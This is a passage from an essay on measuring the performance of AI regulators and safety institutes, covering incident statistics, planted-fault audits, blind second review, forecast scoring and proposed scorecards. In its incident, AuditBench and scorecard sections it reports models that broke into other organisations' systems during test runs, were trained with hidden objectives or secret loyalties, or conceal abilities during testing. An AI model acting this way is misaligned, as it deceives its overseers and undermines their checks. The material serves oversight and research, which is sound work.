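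Incident counts also depend on how each database defines an incident. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, while AIAAIC, another volunteer collection that also accepts "controversies", held 905 (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025)). The monitor run by the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, is broader still. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, so it sometimes records more incidents in a month than the AI Incident Database lists in a year. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, even as they seem to attract more attention.

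Other harms never reach the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to investors. It warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) points out that people often don't know that AI has affected them, so a job applicant rejected by a faulty program may have no reason to report it.

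Anthropic produced a better count in its response to the Hugging Face attack by reporting both the precursors to harm and the number of test runs it reviewed, which is still unusual. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which Claude broke into another organisation's systems. According to Lowenstein Sandler, these incidents involved six runs, or about four in every 100,000.

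The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed until August (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Its count rose by a third because it searched more thoroughly. An assessor who compared developers by their totals would penalise Anthropic for searching and reward any competitor that had not. Regulators can create the same problem if they punish firms simply for reporting, as the FAA recognised when it offered airlines leniency on fines for faults they disclosed.

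*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes borrowing methods from disease surveillance. It divides the number of incidents by a measure of exposure, such as the number of people using a type of chatbot, and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from bursts of public attention. These corrections help, but they cannot reveal unreported incidents.

### Estimating what nobody reported

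With two separate lists of incidents, an assessor can estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a regulator receives 60 reports in a year, outside researchers compile a list of 40 incidents, and 12 appear on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the regulator's 60, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all incidents, their 40 must come from a total of about 200:

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents are on both lists, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 140 to 295.

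The method can distinguish an increase in harm from an improvement in detection. In the table, the regulator's reports rise from 60 to 90 in both versions of the second year.

| | Regulator's reports | Researchers' list | On both | Estimated total | Share the regulator knew about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 | 30% |
| Second year, better detection | 90 | 40 | 18 | 200 | 45% |
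| Second year, more harm | 90 | 60 | 18 | 300 | 30% |

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This is often false. A newspaper story may prompt a developer to file a report, and severe incidents tend to reach every list. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If they doubled the overlap to 24, the estimate would drop to 100. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would make a poor pair because both rely heavily on news reports. Confidential reports to a regulator and complaints collected by hospitals or consumer groups would make a better one.

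The assessor must also match entries across the lists correctly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the OECD monitor sometimes includes composite stories and that the AI Incident Database sometimes groups related events under one title. If the assessor failed to recognise half of the 12 matches, the estimate would double to 400.

Splitting incidents by severity or type before making the estimate removes part of the dependence. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this for deaths at sea, using several reporting systems and estimating the missing incidents separately for each group.

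Correcting for missed cases can change a comparison as well as a total. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) re-examined cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for those sent to the Gulf and 0.38 for the rest. The correction raised them to 0.76 and 0.44, so the ratio between the groups grew from 1.5 to 1.7. A similar correction could reverse the ranking of two AI regulators if one hears about a smaller share of the incidents in its field. The result also depends on the statistical model, with estimates for the group sent to the Gulf ranging from 40 to 53 cases.

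### Following systems by release date

AI systems, like drugs, need equal periods of follow-up, so an assessor should group them by release date and compare the groups at the same age. Here are the serious incidents per 100 systems for three imaginary groups as of the end of 2029.

| Released at the start of | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
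| 2028 | 3 | 9 | – | 9 |
| 2029 | 4 | – | – | 4 |

The table shows that the regulator is getting worse, although the last column suggests that it is improving quickly. The rate after one year has doubled, and the rate after two years has risen by half.

Developers keep changing AI systems after release, so a major update should put the system in a new group with its own release date. The assessor should also adjust for how much each system is used and for early withdrawals, because a product that a firm withdraws after six months can't cause an incident in its third year.

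Reports also arrive late. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added an alleged wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failure of earthquake alerts from February 2023. The database publishes the delay between each incident and its first report, which lets an assessor correct recent figures. If half of past incidents came to light within six months, and 20 incidents are known from the latest half-year, about 40 probably occurred. The correction fails if the delay changes, for instance if a new law speeds up reporting.

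For these reasons, the score should remain open to revision. The assessor can publish a provisional grade for 2027, then revise it every year until 2032 and show how many incidents each revision added. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures for past years. A bonus or budget based on the provisional grade would reward a regulator because some harm had not yet come to light.

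### Did the regulator cause the change?

A fall in harm after a regulator introduces a new rule is weak evidence that the rule worked. The technology may have improved anyway, insurers may have demanded changes, or people may have stopped using the riskiest products. Governments also tend to create rules after an unusually bad year, so an ordinary year would then look like progress. A rise in harm is equally weak evidence of failure when use is growing fast.

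A comparison group removes some of these explanations. Suppose serious errors fall from 10 to 6 per million uses in regulated AI tools, and from 10 to 8 in similar unregulated tools over the same period. The best estimate is that the regulator prevented two errors per million uses, rather than four. This assumes that both kinds of tool would have improved equally without the rule, which the assessor can check by comparing their earlier trends.

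Comparing American states would work badly because developers generally offer the same model everywhere. A rule that makes a model safer in California protects Texans too, so the two states would show no difference in harm even if the rule had worked well.

Comparing groups of systems that come under the rules at different times is more promising. For eight months from December 2027, the new EU rules will cover stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, but not systems built into products. If precursors fall in the first group during those months and in the second only after August 2028, the rules are a likely cause. Firms may comply early, as American banks did when they tidied their accounts before federal examiners arrived, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Detecting a halving in precursors within eight months also takes about 30 precursors a year in each group,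 or over 50 if the old rate is uncertain. The authorities would have to start counting well before December 2027 to establish that old rate.

A regulator can also create its own staggered comparison. If it has the staff to inspect only half of its firms this year, it can choose that half at random and inspect the others next year. The assessor then compares the two halves before the second round begins. The comparison should use incident reports from outside sources, since inspectors will find more faults at the firms they have visited.

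## Testing the regulator's own judgement

An assessor who uses precursors or comparison groups still needs events to count, and a small regulator or a new institute may go years without enough of them. The assessor can instead test the regulator's findings directly by inserting cases whose answer is already known, asking a second team to judge the same cases, scoring the regulator's predictions, or reviewing what it missed.

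### Planted-fault tests

GAO, the US government's auditor, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials in this way. Many construction companies use moisture gauges that contain a little radioactive material, and someone who collected enough of them could build a dirty bomb. GAO warned about weak licensing in 2003, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent its examiners new guidance in 2006. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told the Senate in *Nuclear Security* how GAO checked whether the guidance had worked.

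Investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. One applied for a licence from the NRC and the other from a state that issues its own. Nine days after the investigators posted the NRC application, an examiner phoned, pointed out its defects and explained how to correct them. The licence arrived about four weeks after the application. The state's examiner also phoned promptly, but said she would visit the company's office before granting a licence. The company had no office, so the investigators withdrew the application.

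The NRC examiner would have ranked ahead of the state on a scorecard of speed and helpfulness. The test also showed that the weakness was in the NRC's guidance, which listed 12 checks but let examiners skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion, whereas the state visited every new applicant.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a later round in which investigators rented empty premises for three fictitious companies. Site visits exposed two of them, but in the third case the official accepted the company's assurances without looking closely and granted the licence. One failure in three is almost worthless as a measurement, because the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The round was still useful for diagnosis, since it showed that officials now made the visits but did not all make them carefully. A third round began in 2020, but according to NRC's *Response to the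 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, it tested whether sellers would notice a forged licence, so an assessor should not include its results when counting examiners' mistakes.

Scoring the regulator requires far more cases. Suppose an assessor plants 20 faults and the regulator finds 14. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. If the regulator finds 56 of 80, the rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to 59–80%. To have an 80% chance of noticing an improvement in the detection rate from 50% one year to 70% the next, the assessor would need to plant about 93 faults each year.

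The assessor also has to mix in sound cases and report the false alarms on them next to the detection rate. Otherwise the test fails the refuse-all check, because a regulator that flagged every case would find every planted fault.

### Planted faults in AI models

To test its own judgement, an AI safety institute needs models with a known fault. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model and couldn't examine its internal workings or training data, failed. One model is not enough to establish a detection rate, but the result suggests that a low score may reflect poor access rather than poor judgement.

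In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model by questioning it, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% using the best tool the researchers tried, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts.

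Those averages combine very different results. The best tool's success rate was 83–87% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. An institute's score could therefore rise or fall because the faults were planted differently. The assessor should plant faults in several ways, keep the mix the same from year to year and publish a rate for each method.

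How well a method detects faults also depends on the type of fault. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of conversations from another automated tool, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, and a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37, down from 60. A single detection rate would make the two methods look nearly interchangeable, but an institute would do better to use both.

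Allowing ten guesses was reasonable for comparing tools, but it would be too generous to an institute, because developers would soon stop reading its warnings if nine in ten were wrong. The results are also less precise than the number of attempts suggests. The agent made 896 attempts with each tool, 16 per model, but these covered only 14 behaviours.

These tests are expensive. GAO's first investigation lasted about nine months, and planting a fault in a model takes computing power and specialists. Sectoral regulators can save money by reusing old applications. An assessor might take the application for an approved AI tool that reads medical scans, alter the data so that some patients appear in both the training and test sets, and see whether the reviewers notice.

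A regulator can inflate its score if managers know which cases are tests, so an outside body should plant the faults and tell as few people as possible. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, runs its own covert tests with people who try to carry banned items through checkpoints. FEDweek reports that in 2015 the agency found one programme's earlier results unreliable and its pass rates probably too high.

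Testing can also make a regulator too strict. After the 2007 test, the NRC suspended its licensing programme while it worked out what to change, which delayed genuine applicants. A regulator that expects one failed test to cause a public scandal will want to refuse anything unusual, so it is better to publish results in batches, along with the false alarms.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another team judges the same case without seeing the first team's verdict. This method doesn't require invented cases. Like rotating bank examiners, however, it can show which team is more lenient but not which one is right.

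National AI institutes have done something close to this. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on one model, Llama 3.1 405B, and Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results. Singapore at first reported that the model answered 89.9% of school mathematics problems correctly, while the United States reported 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that their software differed in how it read the answers and how long it allowed them to be. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

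On a reading comprehension test, the scores were 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. Britain and the United States gave margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, though their results were more than nine points apart. A margin that one team calculates from its own runs can't account for differences in how teams run the test, so a minister who reads "82.7 ± 0.3" will be far too confident in the score.

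A more realistic exercise tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing routine office work. In Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the Korean and Singaporean institutes each ran three models through 11 scenarios, ten times per scenario. The table shows the share of runs that met every safety condition.

| Model | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
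| A | 57% | 35% |
| B | 36% | 14% |
| C | 14% | 3% |

The two institutes ranked the models in the same order but reported different shares of fully safe runs. If a rule required half of all runs to be fully safe, model A would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea. The institutes attribute the difference to their test set-ups and the software around the models, so it doesn't show that Singapore is lenient. To compare the teams' judgement, an assessor should have both teams mark the same transcripts.

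A joint exercise in 2025 came closer to that. People in several countries and two AI models marked the same transcripts of AI agents handling tasks that involved fraud or private data. According to *International joint testing exercise*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, the models disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. For example, some agents began to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. People marked this as a failure, but some of the AI markers passed it. An institute that replaces its human markers with AI models to save money could therefore become more lenient without intending to.

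People were inconsistent too. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person might see harm in a transcript where another saw none, and that some forced a verdict on unclear cases while others left them unmarked. The organisers had put the AI markers' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing people, but the verdicts were still available for reference, so the blinding was only partial.

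### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two teams agree is a flattering measure when most cases are sound. Suppose each team flags 10 of the same 100 cases as dangerous, and they have 5 of those in common. They agree on the 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, or 90% in all. But if each had flagged 10 cases at random, they would have agreed on about 82%, made up of 0.1 × 0.1 for joint flags and 0.9 × 0.9 for joint passes. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the teams achieved:

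κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide whether an AI system may be deployed or complies with the law. That minimum applies to a related statistic, which gives almost the same result as kappa here. These two teams fall well short of it, which is unsurprising because each missed half of what the other flagged.

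For a sectoral regulator, reviewing one file in 20 a second time adds roughly 5% to the cost of review. For an AI safety institute, security is a bigger concern than expense, because every additional team with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of risk, from theft of the model to stolen passwords, and note that developers already restrict access because of such fears. They wrote about private evaluators, but developers would probably be just as worried about a foreign government's institute. A second team inside the same institute is safer, though it will share many of the first team's assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to let outsiders mark the transcripts without giving them access to the model.

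The easiest way for a regulator to raise its agreement rate is to send only simple cases for second review, so the assessor should draw the sample at random and add cases that the first team found difficult.

### Scored forecasts

Regulators make predictions all the time, usually in words too vague to check. An institute that calls a risk "significant" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Asking it for a probability and a date makes its prediction possible to check.

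The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, the assessor takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose an institute gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and only the first of them happens:

((0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.137

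A forecaster who said 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Nearly all of the institute's penalty comes from its 0.6 forecast, which was the furthest from the outcome.

The score gives no reward for leaning either way. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the score to expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. An institute that lowers its forecasts to please developers, or exaggerates them to avoid blame, will score worse in the long run. Few other measures pass both the approve-all and the refuse-all checks as clearly.

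Rare events still make scores hard to interpret. If something happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% will score 0.02 without knowing anything about individual cases. The assessor should therefore compare the regulator's score with what it would have earned by always stating the average rate, and ask it to forecast precursors instead of catastrophes. Scores also vary by chance. An institute that correctly gives 50 unrelated events a probability of 0.2 each has an expected score of 0.16, but its actual score will commonly be about 0.03 higher or lower.

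### Turning UK AISI's trends into forecasts

UK AISI already publishes figures that could be used to test its judgement. It estimates the length of hacking task that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two newer models then beat that trend as well.

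Marking the institute down for this would be unfair, because it describes its curve as "not a future prediction". UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) carries a similar warning. But a government preparing for hacking by AI has to make some assumption about next year, and the people running the tests are well placed to advise on it.

UK AISI estimated the task length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. If the best models started there, after a year they would reach about 45 minutes if the length doubled every eight months, or about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. A good question would be whether any model will pass 60 minutes within the year under the same test conditions. A forecaster who trusted the slower trend might say 20%, and one who trusted the faster trend might say 80%. If a model passes, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.64 and the second's is 0.04.

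The published error ranges cannot replace a stated probability. UK AISI found that leaving out any single model would have moved its 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore didn't depend on any one model, but the range is little help in predicting how the next model will perform, as the results of the next two models showed.

Forecast questions also need an outcome that someone will be able to measure. One newer model solved all six of UK AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. The institute should name a fallback in advance, such as a harder test or a panel's verdict. Questions that outsiders can settle are better still, such as whether a freely downloadable model will match today's best closed model on a named public test within six months.

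Forecasting takes only a few hours per case, and a sectoral regulator can do it too. When it approves an AI medical device, its reviewers could record their estimated probability that the device will need a safety correction within two years. An auditor can keep forecasts about sensitive weaknesses sealed until it is safe to publish them.

The assessor should choose the questions, because a regulator could improve its score by choosing easy ones. A regulator's warnings can also change the outcome. If it predicts that users will get round a safeguard, and the developer strengthens the safeguard in response, a useful warning will look like a bad forecast. Making the forecast conditional on the developer releasing that version unchanged avoids this problem, because nobody scores the forecast if the condition isn't met.

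### Reviewing what testing missed

Some serious weaknesses will be discovered only after a model or product is in use. In a review of misses, reviewers go back to the regulator's file on each one and judge whether its work should have caught the problem. An invented example of 20 weaknesses in models that an institute had tested shows why the raw number of misses is a poor guide to the regulator's performance.

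| What the file shows | Weaknesses | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute reported it, and the developer released the model anyway | 6 | Developer |
| The institute ran a relevant test and missed it | 4 | Institute |
| The institute planned a relevant test but lacked the time or access to run it | 5 | Depends on who caused the shortage |
| The weakness came with a later update | 2 | Developer, unless the institute had agreed to test updates |
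| No test then known would have found it | 3 | Nobody, if the institute has since added a test |

Only four of the 20 cases are clearly failures of the institute's judgement. Outside experts should sort the cases, because an institute that sorted its own would be tempted to put most of them in the bottom row.

Hindsight will make those experts too harsh, because the signs in a model's file look obvious once people know that it caused trouble. The assessor can guard against this by mixing in files on similar models that caused no trouble and not telling the experts which are which. If they criticise both sets of files equally often, the missed weaknesses were probably not foreseeable from the files. The experts should also review warnings that turned out to be wrong, since otherwise an institute could avoid misses by warning about everything.

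A careful review might take several days of an expert's time per case, so an institute with many misses may have to review a random sample. It should still review every case in which somebody was hurt.

### Whether anyone acted on the warning

A correct finding does no good if no one acts on it. Defense Daily reported that the TSA's covert testers had submitted nine security weaknesses for repair from 2015 onwards, and that by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any of them through its own process. GAO had watched 26 of the covert tests and thought the testing itself had improved. GAO's *Aviation Security* made nine recommendations, including that the TSA set time limits for dealing with what the tests uncovered.

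The assessor should record when the regulator found each weakness, when it told someone who could fix it, when the fix arrived and whether a new test confirmed that it worked. The median repair time can mislead if it covers only completed repairs, because it leaves out the worst cases, which are still open. The assessor can more safely report the share of weaknesses fixed within 30 and 90 days, counting open cases as not fixed.

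Sometimes the body that gave the warning is not to blame for the delay. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) can't order the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to act. Two of GAO's three recommendations from 2016, on tracking smaller radioactive sources and checking buyers' licences, were still open in March 2026, and in 2024 the NRC's commissioners had tied 2–2 on a proposed rule. This record is relevant to judging the NRC, but it should not lower GAO's score unless GAO's warnings were unclear or wrong.

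An AI safety institute without legal powers is in the same position. It should be accountable for whether its warnings were correct and clear, and whether they reached someone with authority in time to act. The published record should include the developer's response, mainly as evidence about the developer. If several developers ignore well-founded warnings, the government may need to give the institute more power, and lowering its rating would hide that need.

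The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) makes a stronger claim for UK AISI, that its findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies to make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Some evidence is consistent with this. UK AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But the developers had added several new protections of their own, and the published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice.

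A review could find out whether an institute's warnings change release plans by asking each developer to file its plan with an auditor before the developer sees the institute's findings. The plan would give the intended date, the safeguards and any limits on who can use the model. Reviewers could then compare the plan with the actual release, and the developer could explain any changes. The share of warnings that changed a plan should not become a target, because an institute could raise it by making recommendations that are easy to follow. A warning that confirms a developer's existing caution is also useful, even if the plan stays the same.

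### Are the AI tests themselves valid?

All of this assumes that test results are meaningful. Caban doubts that they usually are for AI agents, and cites a study that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular tests. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The papers were not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field, but the sample includes many of the best-known tests.

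Caban argues that the errors multiply. For example, if the tasks preserve 70% of what a test is meant to measure, the simulated users 80% and the marking 75%, the result preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. The formula is a helpful warning against treating each flaw as minor, but Caban presents it as a rule of thumb and could not put a number on the quality of marking for any of the five test set-ups examined.

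Tests also become less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that a question stops distinguishing between models once all the good ones can answer it, and that writing harder questions takes scarcer and more expensive experts. UK AISI's hacking tasks are a clear example. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing the procedures, which would also let an assessor check an institute's methods without revealing the questions.

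The institutes accept much of this criticism. In July 2026 their international network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It tells testers to define what they are measuring before they start and to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation leads testers to favour whatever a machine can easily mark. But it leaves tests of agents, which worry Caban most, largely to other documents.

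Some of the criticism applies more to public tests than to government institutes. Caban cites an analysis of almost 195,000 public test questions, none of which covered self-replication or evading human oversight. UK AISI has private tests for self-replication, on which models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Caban rejects the conclusion that testing is worthless, and the doubts affect some methods of assessment more than others. They affect blind second review most, because two institutes that use the same bad test will agree with each other. They also affect forecasts that are checked against another run of that test, but not forecasts that are checked against events outside the laboratory. Planted faults are less affected because the assessor knows the right answer, although they may be easier or harder to find than natural faults. An assessor who can use only two methods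 should therefore not combine second review with forecasts about test scores.

An institute can also show how far to trust each of its tests by publishing how often human and automated markers agreed, and what score an agent would get by doing nothing. The do-nothing check takes minutes and serves the same purpose as the approve-all check on a regulator's scorecard.

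## Two worked scorecards

An assessor who wants a minister to act on evidence from planted faults, precursors and second reviews has to put it in one document, with fixed definitions and clear criteria for failure. The two scorecards below are proposals for such a document, one for an AI safety institute without legal powers and one for a medicines and devices regulator that approves AI products. Their minimum standards are starting points for debate.

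### What the general methods offer

Malcolm Sparrow, of Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks regulators should report on harms rather than on how busy they were. In *Puzzles of measurement*, Sparrow (2008) expresses the public's demand this way: "If your business is harm-control, show me harms you have controlled." A regulator organised around inspections or prosecutions can't do this, because it can report only worksites visited and fines collected.

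Sparrow recommends naming a harm narrowly enough for a team to work on it. ANZSOG's *Malcolm Sparrow tells NRCoP Conference how to be a problem-centric regulator* (2023) reports the example he gave to a conference of Australian and New Zealand regulators. Reducing back strain among nurses is a project, and a good team might achieve a large reduction in a year or two, whereas aiming thousands of inspections at hospitals because they are dangerous is only targeting. The team has to choose its measure before its remedy, since people who act first tend to measure whether they carried out the plan.

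Sparrow's method works well for an AI tool that misreads scans, but a regulator can't show a 50% reduction in a catastrophe that has never happened. It also lets the regulator choose which harms to count, so the regulator could pick ones that are already declining. Few regulators would list their own wrongful refusals as a harm unless required to.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the 2012 paper *Measuring Regulatory Performance* for the OECD. According to the summary in *Two papers on regulatory performance (OECD)* (2012), it discusses how hard it is to attribute changes in the economy or in people's welfare to regulation, and sets out categories of measures and indicators of outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) explains that the OECD later asked the same question about governments' own procedures,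 such as whether a particular process had actually cut compliance costs or increased benefits.

Effects are easier to attribute to a rule when its evaluation is planned in advance. A note from the Federal Reserve (2025) argues for designing rules with later evaluation in mind, and Susan Dudley suggests in her slides using pilots or different starting dates for different firms to allow comparison. These methods are less suited to AI because they judge a rule by its effects on many firms, while an AI regulator may decide only a few dozen cases a year. They also evaluate the rule and not the officials applying it, who may be careless even if the rule is sound. In *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence*, Coglianese (2015) evaluates the regulator itself, starting with the attributes an excellent one would have. This is the right place to start, but the assessor still has to find measures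 for those attributes.

The National Audit Office's *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016) is the most practical of these guides. It tells regulators to begin with their statutory objectives, map how their activities lead to outcomes, and rate how much influence they have over each measure. The auditors rated measures this way for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, in 2010. They gave a 1 to measures that depended mostly on Ofcom, a 2 to those that depended equally on Ofcom and other factors, and a 3 to those that depended mostly on other factors.

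The guide also recommends combining "lag" indicators, which record what has happened, with "lead" indicators, which give early warning. Its example is British firms' mis-selling of payment protection insurance, the full scale of which became clear only over time. Complaints were a poor measure of current mis-selling because many concerned old sales.

The National Audit Office's guide warns against measures that create perverse incentives but gives no procedure for finding them. A deadline for licensing decisions could create such incentives and still meet nearly every other criterion in the guide, by being well defined, timely, comparable and easy to verify. The approve-all and refuse-all checks provide a procedure for finding these incentives.

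### From a legal duty to a minimum standard

The design takes seven steps. Suppose that a regulator approves AI tools for reading chest scans.

1. State the legal duty. If the law allows a device onto the market only when its benefits outweigh its risks, the assessor knows from the start that approving a harmful device and refusing a useful one are both failures. An institute without a statute needs a written remit with a date on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months.
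2. Name the harms. "Unsafe AI" is too broad to measure. "Tumours that the tool misses in images from older scanners" is about right, and so is "tumours that doctors miss because their hospital has no tool".
3. Trace how the regulator's work could prevent each harm, one link at a time.
4. Choose one measure for each link.
5. Pair every speed measure with a quality measure, for example the time taken to decide with the share of decisions that a blind second review upholds.
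6. Run the approve-all and refuse-all checks on each measure, then on the whole scorecard. A measure that fails can stay if another one catches the failure.
7. Set the minimum standards before anyone sees the results.

For the older scanners, the third and fourth steps might produce this chain. The last column uses the auditors' scale of influence.

| Link | Measure | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers ask how the tool performs on older scanners | Share of files that contain separate results for them | 1 |
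| The firm improves the tool or restricts its use | Share of known weaknesses that the firm has fixed or covered in the instructions | 2 |
| Hospitals follow the restriction | Share of sampled hospitals that keep the tool off older scanners | 3 |
| Doctors miss fewer tumours | Missed tumours per 10,000 scans, found by re-reading a random sample | 3 |

If tumours are still going unnoticed, the chain helps to locate the problem. If a regulator has excellent results on the first two links and poor ones on the third, it needs to find out why hospitals ignore the instructions, rather than make its reviewers stricter. Hospitals may be ignoring the instructions because they can't understand them.

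A complete set of chains would contain far too many measures for a scorecard. The assessor should keep the ones that would change someone's decision and leave the rest to the regulator's managers.

### A scorecard for an AI safety institute

This institute tests models before release and advises ministers, but has to ask developers for access. A model is "sound" if the assessor has planted no fault in it.

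| Measure and definition | Source and frequency | Likely manipulation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found: share of planted faults that testers identify | Outside body that plants them; yearly | Managers learn which models are tests | Tell very few people, and vary the timing |
| False alarms: share of sound models that testers call seriously faulty | Same exercise; yearly | Testers word the verdict to fit either answer | Require a yes or no before revealing the answer |
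| Test plan completed: share of planned tests finished before release | Plan filed in advance, and test logs; every model | Staff plan fewer tests | An outside expert reviews each plan |
| Time to warn: days from the first test run that reveals a serious weakness to a written warning | Test logs; quarterly | Staff put off recording the finding | Start the clock from the computer's log |
| Needless delay: days that a release slipped at the institute's request when the extra tests found nothing serious | Release plans that developers file with an auditor; yearly | Developers blame the institute for their own delays | Count only written requests |
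| Forecast accuracy: improvement in Brier score over always stating the average rate | Sealed forecasts; yearly | Staff choose easy questions | An outside body sets the questions |
| Avoidable misses: serious weaknesses that emerge later and that the tests should have caught | Incident reports and the institute's files; yearly, with revisions for three years | Staff call every miss unforeseeable | Outside experts judge the files blind |
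| Repairs: share of serious weaknesses that the developer fixes within 90 days | Retests; quarterly | Staff report mostly easy weaknesses | Outside experts grade the severity |

An institute's equivalent of approving everything is reassuring ministers about every model, and its equivalent of refusing everything is raising the alarm about every model. An institute that always reassured ministers would find no planted faults. One that always raised the alarm would find them all, but it would also raise a false alarm about every sound model and cause needless delays if developers heeded its requests. Time to warn fails the second check when used alone, because an institute that warns about everything can do so on the first day, so it has to be reported alongside false alarms.

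The scorecard deliberately omits the number of models tested, because making it a target would reward short tests and good relations with the labs. The institute should still publish a list of the important models it did not see and say who decided it would not see them, because ministers need to know what the advice they receive leaves out.

The auditors' scale can also be used to decide which measures should have minimum standards. Faults found, false alarms and time to warn should be rated 1 because they depend mainly on the institute's staff. As an opening proposal, the institute should find at least 60% of planted faults, raise false alarms about no more than 10% of sound models, and send warnings within five working days. Repairs should be rated 3 and have no minimum, because otherwise the institute would fail when a developer ignored good advice.

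The 60% minimum needs a trial run first. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI agent with the best of the tools identified 58% of planted behaviours, so it would have missed a 60% minimum on those models. On easier faults, a careless team might meet the same minimum. An assessor could give two or three experienced outside teams the same faults and the same access that the institute will have, and base the minimum on what they find.

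The planted faults should include models that hide an ability during testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that even compulsory testing is not enough if a model can conceal what it can do. An institute that finds every fault except the hidden abilities could have a respectable average and still miss the models that matter most. The assessor should therefore report results for hidden abilities on a separate line.

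### A scorecard for a medicines and devices regulator

A regulator with the power to refuse has more ways to do harm by being strict, so its scorecard gives more space to delay and wrongful refusal. The measures cover only AI products, because thousands of routine decisions about other devices would otherwise dominate the results.

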